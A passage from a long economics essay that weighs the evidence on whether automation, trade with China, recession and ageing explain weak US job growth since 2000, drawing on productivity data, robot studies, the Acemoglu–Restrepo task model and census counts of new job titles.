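| Jobs, year 20 = 100 | 55 | 100 | 122 |

If both lines are set to 100 at the start, they meet again in year 40, which might suggest that jobs and productivity go together in the long run. Setting the same figures to 100 in year 20 produces a great decoupling. The slowdown in job growth is there in both versions, but changing the base year can make a gap appear or vanish. The close match between the American lines before 2000 is therefore weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because two things that each grow by about 2 per cent a year will track each other even if they are unrelated.

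Jobs grew so fast before 2000 partly because more people were available to fill them. Conversable Economist pointed to the baby boomers, who reached working age from the 1960s to the 1980s, and to the women who moved into paid work. The second change can raise employment a lot even if the population doesn't grow. Suppose a country has 500 men and 500 women aged 25 to 54, and 90 per cent of the men have jobs. If the share of women with jobs rises from 35 to 70 per cent, employment grows from 625 to 800, or 28 per cent. In the United States, the share of women in that age group with jobs rose from about a third in the late 1940s to about three-quarters by 2000, so it could not rise that much again.

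Ageing, by contrast, lowers the employment-to-population ratio. A population of 1,000 adults might have 800 people under 65, three-quarters of whom work, and 200 older people, a fifth of whom work, which makes 640 jobs. If 100 of the younger adults pass 65 and each group's employment rate stays the same, the number of jobs falls to 585 and the ratio falls from 64 to 58.5 per cent, without any change in technology. For this reason economists often look at people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished school and have not yet retired.

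### Is labour productivity the right line?

Other critics went after the productivity line. The Breakthrough Institute's *It’s Not About the Machines*, a reply published in December 2012, argued that output per hour is a poor gauge of technology because it also rises when workers have more equipment or when the workforce becomes more skilled. It preferred total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two are related like this:

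growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

If capital's share of income is one third and a recession cuts hours of work by 6 per cent while every factory and office stays in place, capital per hour rises by about 6 per cent and output per hour by about 2 per cent, without any new technology. The Breakthrough Institute cited John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who found that this had happened in the recession. Total factor productivity fell sharply, but labour productivity held up better because hours plunged and because less skilled workers lost their jobs disproportionately, which raised the average skill of those who remained. The last part of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's chart is therefore poor evidence of the effects of technology.

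The Breakthrough Institute went further and said the gap between jobs and productivity had been open for more than thirty years. This is less convincing. When it replaced labour productivity with total factor productivity, the two lines did separate around 1979, but employment pulled ahead, which is if anything the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and McAfee described. The Breakthrough Institute attributed this to a long shift from manufacturing to services, where productivity is harder to raise. Manufacturing fell from about 40 per cent of private non-farm jobs in 1947 to 11 per cent in 2010.

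Total factor productivity also has a weakness as a test of this argument, because it tends to understate automation. When a warehouse buys robots and lays off pickers, much of the gain in output per hour comes from extra capital per hour, which total factor productivity leaves out. Neither line isolates what Brynjolfsson and McAfee were worried about.

In 2013 Autor doubted that American productivity had risen robustly over the previous decade. If it had not, he thought, a sluggish economy might be enough to explain the weak job growth. He was largely right about the later part of the period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew by only 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, well below the long-run 2.2 per cent. Brynjolfsson admitted the slowdown in 2015 but expected it to pass. He said productivity growth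 had also been low from 1906 to 1928, when businesses were first adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine, and had soared once they learned to use them.

### The measures in 2026

Productivity growth has picked up, averaging 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Jobs and incomes have also recovered, though not as much.

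| Measure | 2000 | 2011 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-sector jobs | 111 million | 110 million | about 133 million (March 2026) |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 81.5 per cent | 75.1 per cent | 80.2 per cent (June 2026) |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 64.4 per cent | 58.4 per cent | 59.3 per cent (November 2026) |

Private employment has grown by more than 20 million since 2011, so the claim, taken literally, did not hold for long. The figure of 133 million is calculated from the job gains and losses in *Business Employment Dynamics*, which covers slightly fewer workers than the payroll survey. But the gap on the original chart is wider than ever. Since the end of 2007, productivity has risen by about 39 per cent and private employment by about 15 per cent.

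The productivity and employment lines had no realistic chance of meeting again. If private employment had grown since 2000 at productivity's long-run rate of 2.2 per cent a year, private employers would now need about 195 million workers. That is more than the whole American labour force of about 170 million, which includes the unemployed and government workers. The gap between the lines is therefore weak evidence about whether there are enough jobs.

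The employment ratio at ages 25 to 54 is a better guide, and it has recovered about four-fifths of its fall between 2000 and 2011. The remaining shortfall is among men. The Washington think tank CEPR reported that 74.9 per cent of women aged 25 to 54 had jobs in June 2026, about the same as in 2000. The figure for men works out at between 85 and 86 per cent, down from 89 per cent in 2000. The ratio for all adults has barely recovered, but ageing accounts for much of that.

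The recovery had slipped by mid-2026. The ratio for ages 25 to 54 fell by 0.6 percentage points in June alone, to its lowest level since December 2022, and CEPR thought a fall that large was almost certainly real. Nearly all of it came from people leaving the labour force, while unemployment in the age group fell slightly. Gould (2026) noted in *USMNT team soars, job growth does not* that employment across all ages fell by 507,000 that month on the household survey, even though employers reported 57,000 more jobs.

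The latest figures are just as hard to interpret. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that private employers added only 6,000 jobs in November and that government cuts brought total employment down by 6,000. The unemployment rate fell anyway because the labour force shrank. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work have it and employers have few idle people left to hire. That may be right, but the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking, a complaint *The Triple Revolution* made in 1964.

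In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee could say that the median household earned less than in 1998, but that is no longer true. The Census Bureau put median household income at $83,730 in 2024, more than a tenth above its 1999 level after inflation, although a change in the survey's questions accounts for part of the rise. Median income has still lagged behind productivity, growing by something like half a per cent a year since 1999 while output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent.

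Labour's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has moved furthest in the direction they feared. McAfee said in 2015 that it had held steady for decades and fallen sharply since 2000. It was above 60 per cent in 2000. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 per cent in the non-farm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The arithmetic is straightforward:

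labour's share = real hourly pay ÷ output per hour

Over the year to that quarter, real hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent and output per hour by 2.4 per cent, which implies that the share fell by about 1.7 per cent, or nearly one percentage point. This is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for consumer prices, which do not move exactly with the prices of what businesses produce. As recently as the last quarter of 2025, the Bureau had put the share at 53.8 per cent. The share can fall without employment falling, so its decline fits Brynjolfsson and McAfee's modest claim, that growth can pass many workers by, much better than their claim about the number of jobs.

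### Fewer jobs created, and fewer destroyed

If machines were destroying jobs at an increasing rate, gross job losses should have risen. *Business Employment Dynamics*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1992, shows that in the late 1990s private employers added jobs equal to roughly 8 per cent of employment each quarter and cut about 7.5 per cent. Both rates are now far lower.

| Period | Jobs gained, per cent of employment | Jobs lost, per cent of employment |
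|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 2019 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Year to March 2026 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In the first quarter of 2026 employers added 7.38 million jobs and cut 7.29 million, each about 5.5 per cent of employment. Churn, the sum of these two rates, has fallen from roughly 15.5 per cent a quarter in the late 1990s to 11 per cent. The main exception to this decline was the pandemic, when employers cut 20.2 million jobs in the three months to June 2020 for reasons unrelated to automation.

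Brynjolfsson and McAfee were aware of the decline, and by 2015 they worried that American business had become less dynamic. That loss of dynamism is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology was destroying jobs unusually fast. However, the figures measure only the net change in jobs at each workplace, so a bank branch that replaces ten clerks with ten software engineers shows no job losses. Technology could be transforming work inside firms without affecting these totals.

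Job growth has been weak recently because employers have been creating jobs more slowly than in 2019 while cutting them at the same rate. The difference between the two rates has almost disappeared. In the six months to September 2025, job destruction exceeded job creation by 410,000 jobs. Employers then added a net 697,000 over the following six months. Losses exceeded gains in seven of the 41 quarters from the start of 2016 to March 2026, so such quarters are not very rare. Still, private employment grew by only 287,000, or about 0.2 per cent, in the year to March 2026, and job creation and destruction are closer to even than they usually are outside a recession.

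### Robert Atkinson's bet

In 2015, when predictions of large-scale job loss were becoming common, the sceptic Robert Atkinson made a ten-year wager on Long Bets, a site for public predictions. Atkinson heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours automation. He bet that in June 2025 the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would be above 60 per cent and unemployment would be below 7.5 per cent.

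He won on both counts. Unemployment that month was 4.1 per cent (Calculated Risk, 2025, *Comments on June Employment Report*), and the think tank FREOPP gave the participation rate as 62.3 per cent. Metaculus' *Longbets series*, a forecasting question on the same terms, resolved "Yes". Atkinson, in the ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?*, took the result as support for his view that automation will not cause long-term unemployment or net job losses.

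The bet was easier to win than that suggests. Unemployment was already about 5.3 per cent in June 2015, so it could have risen by two points and he could still have won. His two thresholds together allowed the share of adults with jobs to fall to 60 × 0.925, or 55.5 per cent. Even in the worst months after the 2007 to 2009 recession, about 58 per cent of American adults had jobs. He also set no condition on the number of jobs, pay or labour's share of income.

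The result counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment within a decade. Brynjolfsson and McAfee never gave a date for their warning, and Brynjolfsson had declined to call the split between growth and jobs permanent, so neither man lost the bet. The bet also closed only two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, which left little time for generative AI to affect the result.

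## Was technology the cause of weak job growth after 2000?

American job growth began to slow well before the financial crisis. The chart of productivity and jobs shows that the two lines separated but not why, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee needed other evidence that digital technology was the cause.

### The same trends in different countries

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued mainly by comparing countries. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that income inequality had also grown over thirty years in Sweden, Finland and Germany, though it remained lower there than in the United States, and that the middle class had shrunk in many countries. These countries have very different ideas about how capitalism should treat people, so he doubted that changes in social policy alone were responsible, and he and McAfee thought technology was the common force.

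McAfee also cited a finding by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that labour's share of income had fallen in 42 of 59 countries, including China, Mexico and India. They concluded that information technology had made machinery and equipment cheaper, so companies spent more on capital and less on labour.

This is good evidence against a purely American explanation, such as a change in US tax law. It is weaker evidence that technology was the cause, because these countries had other things in common, including rapid growth in trade. But the fall in China counts against the simplest trade explanation, in which work moves from rich countries to poor ones and workers in the poor ones gain.

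The bigger problem, as with the American figures, is that labour's share can fall without anybody losing a job. Suppose a firm spends $60 on wages and $40 on machines, and machines become a quarter cheaper. If the firm then buys 60 per cent more of them, it spends $48 on machines, and the share going to wages drops from 60 to 56 per cent, though the firm still employs the same people at the same pay. The cross-country figures are therefore weak evidence of whether technology held down the number of jobs.

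### A gradual cause and a sudden slump

Labour economists were sceptical from the start. Richard Freeman of Harvard told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that "no one really knows" why job growth had been so slow, because it is very hard to separate the effects of technology from other influences on the economy. He doubted that technology could change enough industries quickly enough to explain the figures. Autor shared this doubt. He thought computers had changed the kinds of jobs people did, sometimes for the worse, more than the number of jobs.

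Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt made a similar argument about pay in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013). Many economists blamed computers for rising wage inequality because computers were shifting employment away from middle-wage occupations. But as Schmitt explained in an article for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, that shift had been going on almost continuously since the 1950s, and wages grew quickly at all pay levels until the 1970s. That makes it hard to blame the shift for the later rise in inequality.

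Their paper is about wage inequality, so it does not directly test the claim about jobs, and its argument applies only in part. A steady trend cannot by itself explain a sudden break, but the chessboard story gave Brynjolfsson and McAfee a reason to expect technology's effects to speed up. They still needed to show that this happened around 2000, and in the industries that used the most technology.

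### Imports from China

Trade changed abruptly at about the time job growth weakened. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5 per cent in 1991 to 10.9 per cent in 2001, and then to 23.1 per cent in 2011. American manufacturing employment, which had stayed at about 17 million through the 1990s, fell by 18.7 per cent between 2000 and 2007.

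Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, compared narrowly defined manufacturing industries to see whether those facing the fastest growth in Chinese imports lost the most jobs. Because imports can also rise when an American industry is declining for domestic reasons, they used the growth of China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing strength as an exporter.

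They estimated that Chinese competition directly eliminated 560,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, about a tenth of the 5.8 million that disappeared. Including suppliers raises the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. American iron ore mines, for example, sell 83 per cent of their output to manufacturers, so they shrink when steel mills do. A separate comparison of local areas, which also captures the effect of laid-off workers spending less in nearby shops, gave 2.4 million.

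They expected workers who left the shrinking factories to find jobs in other local industries, as the compensation argument predicts, but they found no reliable sign that this happened. This result casts doubt on the assumption that the economy quickly absorbs displaced workers, whatever displaced them.

These totals may leave out jobs created when cheap imports leave consumers with more money to spend on other things. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found large net job losses from imports between 2000 and 2007 but none between 2007 and 2015. They also found that manufacturers in areas with many educated workers, such as the coasts, replaced factory jobs with jobs in research and marketing, while manufacturers in places like the Midwest did not.

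Trade and technology are also hard to separate completely. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that when the United States gave up the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods, American plants shifted towards production methods that need less labour. Machines that firms bought in response to Chinese competition may therefore have replaced some of the workers whose jobs economists count as lost to trade.

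### Housing, recessions and ageing

The housing boom hid much of this damage. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo found that growth in housing-related jobs offset nearly all the decline in manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. When the boom ended, manufacturing was still losing jobs and construction no longer made up for the losses. The three economists attribute roughly 40 per cent of the fall in employment between 2007 and 2011 to manufacturing. The bust explains why total employment fell when it did, but some of the weakness began earlier.

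More than three-quarters of the fall in the share of adults with jobs between 2000 and 2011 came with the decade's second recession and its aftermath. The share slipped from 64.4 per cent in 2000 to 63.0 per cent in 2007, a period that included the mild recession of 2001, and then fell to 58.4 per cent by 2011. Recessions can reduce employment for years. Danny Yagan estimated that places where unemployment rose by one percentage point more in 2007 to 2009 had an employment rate 0.3 points lower in 2015. He could not be sure how much of that was a lasting effect of the recession and how much came from local problems that had never gone away.

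Ageing works slowly but adds up. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed the evidence for 1999 to 2018, when the ratio fell by 3.8 percentage points. If every age group had kept working at its 1999 rate, changes in the mix of ages would have lowered the ratio by 3.8 points, which is the whole of the fall. It would be a mistake to stop there, though, because other changes cancelled out:

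| Change between 1999 and 2018 | Effect on the share of adults with jobs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Older population | −3.8 |
| Less work among people aged 16 to 54 | −2.7 |
| More work among people aged 55 and over | +1.6 |
| Growth of the groups whose employment rates were rising | +1.0 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The drop among people aged 16 to 54 is the one that needs an economic explanation, though not all of it looks like a shortage of jobs. When the calculation also allows for education, students aged 16 to 24 who stopped working while at school account for about 1.0 point. Adults aged 25 to 54 who had finished high school or had some college account for another 1.5 points, and competition from imports or machines would be most likely to hurt this group.

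### What robots did to local employment

The best-known direct test of automation concerns industrial robots, machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied changes in jobs and wages across 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

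Nobody had good counts of robots by area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. Suppose a fifth of a town's workers make cars and the rest work in shops. If the car industry nationally adds 10 robots per thousand workers and shops add none, the town's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. They then used robot adoption in Europe, where firms were ahead of American ones, to separate adoption driven by better technology from adoption driven by problems peculiar to the United States.

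They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to an area with no exposure. The invented town's employment ratio would fall by about 0.8 points. The estimated loss works out at roughly six jobs per robot, including jobs in local shops and construction lost because people had less to spend. Men lost more jobs than women, and most of the losses were in manufacturing.

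The results hold up under several checks. Areas that later became exposed to robots had no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, and leaving out Detroit, the most exposed area, makes little difference. The method would still mislead if something other than robots hurt the same industries in both Europe and America. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the estimated effect on employment was about 40 per cent smaller and the effect on wages about 40 per cent larger. They suggested that falling wages may have brought some of the jobs back. The compensation argument predicts this kind of adjustment, but it leaves workers with lower pay.

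The same method showed no loss of jobs or wages from other kinds of information technology. This matters for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument because their book was mostly about computers and software, and robots were only one of its examples.

Studies of other countries are also less alarming. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots raised annual labour productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points, which added roughly 5 per cent to productivity over the whole period. They found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of jobs going to low-skilled workers fell. Small losses in total employment could still have gone undetected.

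Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, found that the effects of robots on productivity and low-skilled jobs appear when one compares industries that use many robots with industries that use hardly any, but collapse when one looks only at the heavy users. If robots were the cause, an industry that added a lot of them should also differ from one that added a moderate number. The effects in the first comparison could come from other differences between industries, since car making and education differ in many ways besides robot use.

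Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany, which has many more robots per worker than the United States. They found that each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about two jobs between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. This suggests that robots don't have to reduce total employment. The result may not apply to the United States, however, because German exporters were thriving for much of that time and Germany makes many robots itself.

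### Why local losses do not add up to a national total

A local comparison measures only the difference between places, so it misses anything that affects all of them equally. Multiplying the six jobs lost per robot by the number of robots in the country can therefore give the wrong national total. The following invented example has two towns of the same size, one of which gets robots.

| | Change in jobs, town with robots | Change in jobs, town without | Difference | Change in total jobs |
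|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect outside the town | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Cheaper goods help both towns | −60 | +40 | −100 | −20 |
| Lower spending hurts both towns | −130 | −30 | −100 | −160 |

An economist who compared the towns would find a difference of 100 jobs each time, although the national loss ranges from 20 to 160. To estimate the national loss from that difference, economists need a model of how places affect each other.

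Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which areas that do not use robots benefit from cheaper goods and a share of the extra profits. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points, and each robot eliminates 3.3 jobs, compared with six in the local estimate. They assumed, among other things, that robots cut costs by about 30 per cent and that one robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They advised more caution about the national figure than about the local one.

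The estimates of jobs lost to Chinese imports have the same problem, but it is less clear whether they are too high or too low. Acemoglu and colleagues called their industry-based total a conservative lower bound because it leaves out the jobs lost when spending falls across the economy. Abraham and Kearney pointed out that it also leaves out the jobs that low prices create elsewhere, so it could be too high.

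### What about computers?

Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested the effect of computers more directly by comparing local areas from 1980 to 2007. Some areas began with many clerical and production jobs made up of routine tasks, which computers can take over easily. Others were more exposed to Chinese imports. The two groups hardly overlapped, so the researchers could separate the effects of computers from those of imports.

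Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the employment rate by 1.21 percentage points among people without a college education and by 0.53 points among those with one. Exposure to computers, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the overall employment rate. Routine jobs disappeared, but jobs in other occupations tended to replace them. Women's employment rate, however, fell by 1.8 points a decade in an area heavily exposed to computers relative to a lightly exposed one.

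In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues directly challenged Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument. The title refers to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The five economists followed 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and measured the share of each industry's investment that went to computers. If computers were replacing workers by making industries more efficient, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that used them most. Those industries' costs should also have fallen, so they should have sold more.

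Output per worker rose much faster in the computer-intensive industries, but almost entirely because some of them made computers. Among the other 359 industries, heavy users of computers were only a few percentage points ahead at their peak in the late 1990s, and by 2009 they had lost that lead. Industries that made more use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but this relative gain levelled off by about 1999.

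More surprisingly, output in the heavy users fell relative to other industries from the 1990s. They had higher output per worker only because they cut jobs faster than production. Inelastic demand cannot explain the fall in output, because even then a cheaper product should not sell less. The job losses resemble the workerless factory that Brynjolfsson and McAfee feared, but they stopped around 2000, just when technology was supposed to have begun holding down employment.

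Acemoglu and colleagues noted two limits of this test. It covers only manufacturing, and computers may have transformed shops, banks and offices instead. It also compares industries with each other, so it would miss a change that affected all of them at once.

### How much of the slump was due to technology?

Abraham and Kearney ranked the causes by how much each lowered the employment ratio between 1999 and 2018, but they could estimate the effects of only five. The last column gives their estimates as numbers of jobs, based on an adult population of about 258 million.

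| Cause | Effect on the ratio, percentage points | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Import competition from China | −0.92 | 2.4 million |
| Industrial robots | −0.43 | 1.1 million |
| More people receiving disability benefits | −0.17 | 0.4 million |
| More people with prison records | −0.12 | 0.3 million |
| Higher minimum wages | −0.10 | 0.3 million |

They judged that immigration and the expansion of food assistance and public health insurance had almost no effect. They could not tell how much childcare problems, opioids, video games or occupational licensing had mattered. They also warned that the causes interact. For example, if disability benefits had been harder to get, fewer of the workers who lost their jobs to imports might have left the labour force.

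The figure for robots is probably too high. Abraham and Kearney multiplied the roughly 200,000 robots that American firms added by 5.6 jobs lost per robot, an estimate from a 2017 draft of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper. The estimate in the published version is 3.3, which gives about 660,000 lost jobs, or 0.26 percentage points.

These numbers cover a longer period than Brynjolfsson and McAfee had in mind, but they roughly limit how much of the slump robots and trade with China could explain. If the share of adults with jobs had stayed at its 2000 level, about 14 million more Americans would have been working in 2011. Even if firms had already installed by 2011 all the robots they added up to 2018, robots would explain only about 5 per cent of that gap, or 8 per cent using the older estimate. Trade with China would explain 14 to 17 per cent. Most of the rest came from the recession and ageing.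 Firms kept adding robots after 2011, yet the share of adults with jobs recovered to 60.4 per cent by 2018, which is hard to explain if machines had caused most of the fall.

The years before the recession are a fairer test, because Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasised them and because the shortfall was smaller. The share of adults in work fell from 64.4 to 63.0 per cent, equivalent to about 3.2 million jobs. Firms added 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, which would have eliminated about 400,000 jobs at 3.3 jobs per robot. If all those losses had come after 2000, robots would explain an eighth of the shortfall. Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate of 756,000 jobs would raise this to about a quarter, but it leaves out the benefits to other places. Chinese competition may explain more than half, if most of its damage came before 2007, as Bloom and colleagues' results suggest.

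Other digital technology is harder to assess, because nobody counts office software the way the robot industry counts robots. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's results suggest that its effect on total employment was close to zero up to 2007, though not on women's employment. Brynjolfsson's confidence in 2013 that technology was behind the weak job growth therefore looks misplaced. Technology probably eliminated some jobs in those years, mostly in factories, but the evidence suggests it was a minor cause of the slump.

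## Is new work created as fast as old work is automated?

Even if technology played only a small part in the slump after 2000, machines could still be taking over work slightly faster than new work appears. Counts of jobs gained and lost would not reveal this slow, steady shortfall, because they record only how much workplaces grow or shrink. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists who studied American robots, have a model that uses two numbers to compare the automation of old work with the creation of new work, and they have tried to measure which was faster.

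### Tasks instead of jobs

In the model, producing things means completing a range of tasks. Imagine them along a line, with the tasks that suit machines best at one end and those that suit people best at the other. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines do every task below a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, every stretch of the line receives the same spending, which gives

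labour's share of income = N − I

wage = (N − I) × output per worker

Automation raises I, and new tasks raise N. Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.35. People do the tasks from 9.35 to 10 and receive 65 per cent of income. If further automation raises I to 9.40, labour's share falls to 60 per cent. If N also rises, to 10.05, the share returns to 65 per cent. The line now begins at 9.05, so the oldest tasks, which machines were doing, are no longer done. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the arrival of new tasks for people reinstatement.

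As in the compensation argument, automation also raises output, because firms adopt machines that do a task more cheaply than people. By the wage equation, if labour's share falls from 0.65 to 0.60, output per worker has to rise by 8.3 per cent to keep the wage where it was, since 0.65 / 0.60 = 1.083.

Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than people. While the stock of machinery is fixed, automating a slice d of the line multiplies output per worker by r^d, where r is the cost of using a person for those tasks divided by the cost of using a machine. For a slice of 0.05, r has to be about 5 for output to rise enough. If the machines are only 10 per cent cheaper than people, output per worker rises by about half a per cent and wages fall by about 7 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies and give automated shop checkouts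 as an example. Mediocre machines therefore hurt wages most, which is awkward for anyone who worries mainly about how capable computers are becoming. Firms may respond to automation by investing in more machinery, which raises output per worker further and can bring wages back up, but that takes time.

The simplest version assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so displacement lowers pay and does not cause unemployment. Displacement would reduce the number of jobs only if something like Brynjolfsson and McAfee's third possibility occurred, in which pay falls below what people will accept.

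Displacement can be very fast in a single occupation. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AT&T installed mechanical switches in one American city after another between 1920 and 1940. Within a decade of the change, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Over the decades, however, labour's share has both risen and fallen, and the variety of work has grown. If nothing ever raised N, such changes could only have reduced labour's share and crowded people into a narrower range of work.

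### What the industry accounts suggest

Nobody records I and N, so in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred their movements from national accounts for about 60 industries. They took the change in labour's share of income in each industry and subtracted the part they estimated was due to wages rising or falling relative to the cost of capital. They interpreted the remainder as a change in the tasks people do. Over each five-year period, they counted a negative remainder in an industry towards displacement and a positive one towards reinstatement.

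| Effect on the demand for labour, per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net | −0.01 | −0.35 |

In the forty years to 1987, new tasks added almost exactly as much demand for labour as automation removed. In the next thirty years they added only half as much as automation removed, and the total shortfall came to roughly 10 per cent of the demand for labour. About two-thirds of the change came from automation displacing labour faster, and the rest from new tasks being created more slowly.

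The method assumes that an industry either automates or gains new tasks over a five-year period, but never both. If machines take over 3 per cent of the work in banking while new tasks add 2 per cent, the method records 1 per cent of displacement and no reinstatement. Displacement and reinstatement are therefore probably both larger than estimated, but the difference between them is not affected.

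The method also treats every unexplained fall in labour's share as automation. If a few large firms come to dominate an industry and raise their prices, profits grow faster than wages, and the method records displacement although no machine has replaced anyone. Moving labour-intensive stages of production abroad can have the same effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against other evidence and found that industries with more robots and more routine work had shifted against labour, while those with more new job titles had shifted towards it. This makes automation a plausible explanation for much of the pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern automation caused.

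These estimates are the closest anyone has come to measuring whether the balance broke. They support part of the claim that it did, because they show that new work stopped keeping pace with automation. The change may have begun well before the 2000s, though, and the estimates cannot date it precisely, because the dividing line at 1987 is only where one set of industry accounts replaces another.

These estimates also concern the total amount employers pay for labour at a given level of output, not the number of jobs. Output per hour grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, several times the annual shortfall, so the demand for labour kept rising. American employers added more than 40 million jobs over those thirty years. A net loss of 0.35 per cent a year is enough to hold down pay for a generation, but it does not seem large enough to eliminate the need for workers.

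### Counting new job titles

A more direct approach is to look for new work itself. When Americans fill in the census, they describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks sort the answers with an index of tens of thousands of job titles. If the clerks keep meeting a title that does not fit, managers at the Census Bureau decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of this index to find the titles that the bureau added between 1940 and 2018. It excludes rewordings such as "software applications developer", because the index already had "software developer".

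The Census Bureau added "mental-health counselor" to its index of occupations in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People did all three jobs earlier, but there were too few of them to need a title. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventor in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. Many new titles are specialised versions of old work, such as electricians who install solar panels, and some result more from changing tastes or incomes than from technology.

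Autor and his co-authors estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. These are approximations, because the bureau does not publish the number of people in each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the researchers assumed that 5 per cent of its workers held them.

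The 60 per cent figure has become a standard reply to worries about automation. Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, cited it in a talk that MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* reported in October 2026, and concluded that "technology is routinely a net creator of jobs". He also cited an estimate that personal computers eliminated 3.5 million American jobs and created 19 million. Google sells AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, and the census figure does not support it. The Census Bureau rarely deletes obsolete job titles, so the index records new kinds of work but not the loss of old ones. A country could have 60 per cent of its workers in new titles and still have fewer jobs than before.

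The estimate is also probably too high. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues took the confidential answers that people wrote on the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, and matched each one to a job title. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011 to 2023 held jobs whose titles the bureau had added since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about one in three, because it assumes that a new title gets its full share of workers at once, when many take years to catch on.

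They could not check the 60 per cent figure in the same way, because the bureau overhauled its occupation codes in the 1970s. If that figure were too high by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. The correction should probably be smaller, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to attract workers.

The new count also gives a rough idea of whether new work is arriving more slowly than it used to. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers held titles less than twenty years old, or 3.6 per cent for each decade of new titles. The modern figure is 3.7 per cent a decade. That looks steady, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that reinstatement had slowed by a quarter. But the 1950 and modern rates are hard to compare, because the number of people in a new title does not grow evenly over time and the two sets of answers had to be matched in different ways. The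 researchers warn against reading the similar rates as proof that new work is as common as it was. Still, the count gives no sign that new work is arriving faster to make up for faster automation.

### Who gets the new work?

The kind of new work has changed more clearly than the amount. In 1950 more than four in ten people in new job titles worked in production or clerical jobs, in the middle of the pay range. Now more than four in ten are professionals or managers. People without four years of college used to find new work mostly in factories and offices, but now more of their new jobs are in health care and personal services than in production and clerical work. These service jobs typically pay less.

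Workers in new jobs are also younger, more urban and better educated than other workers, even within the same detailed occupation. After allowing for occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than people whose education ended with high school, a large difference when the average is 18.3 per cent. New work may therefore do little to help a displaced factory worker in his fifties.

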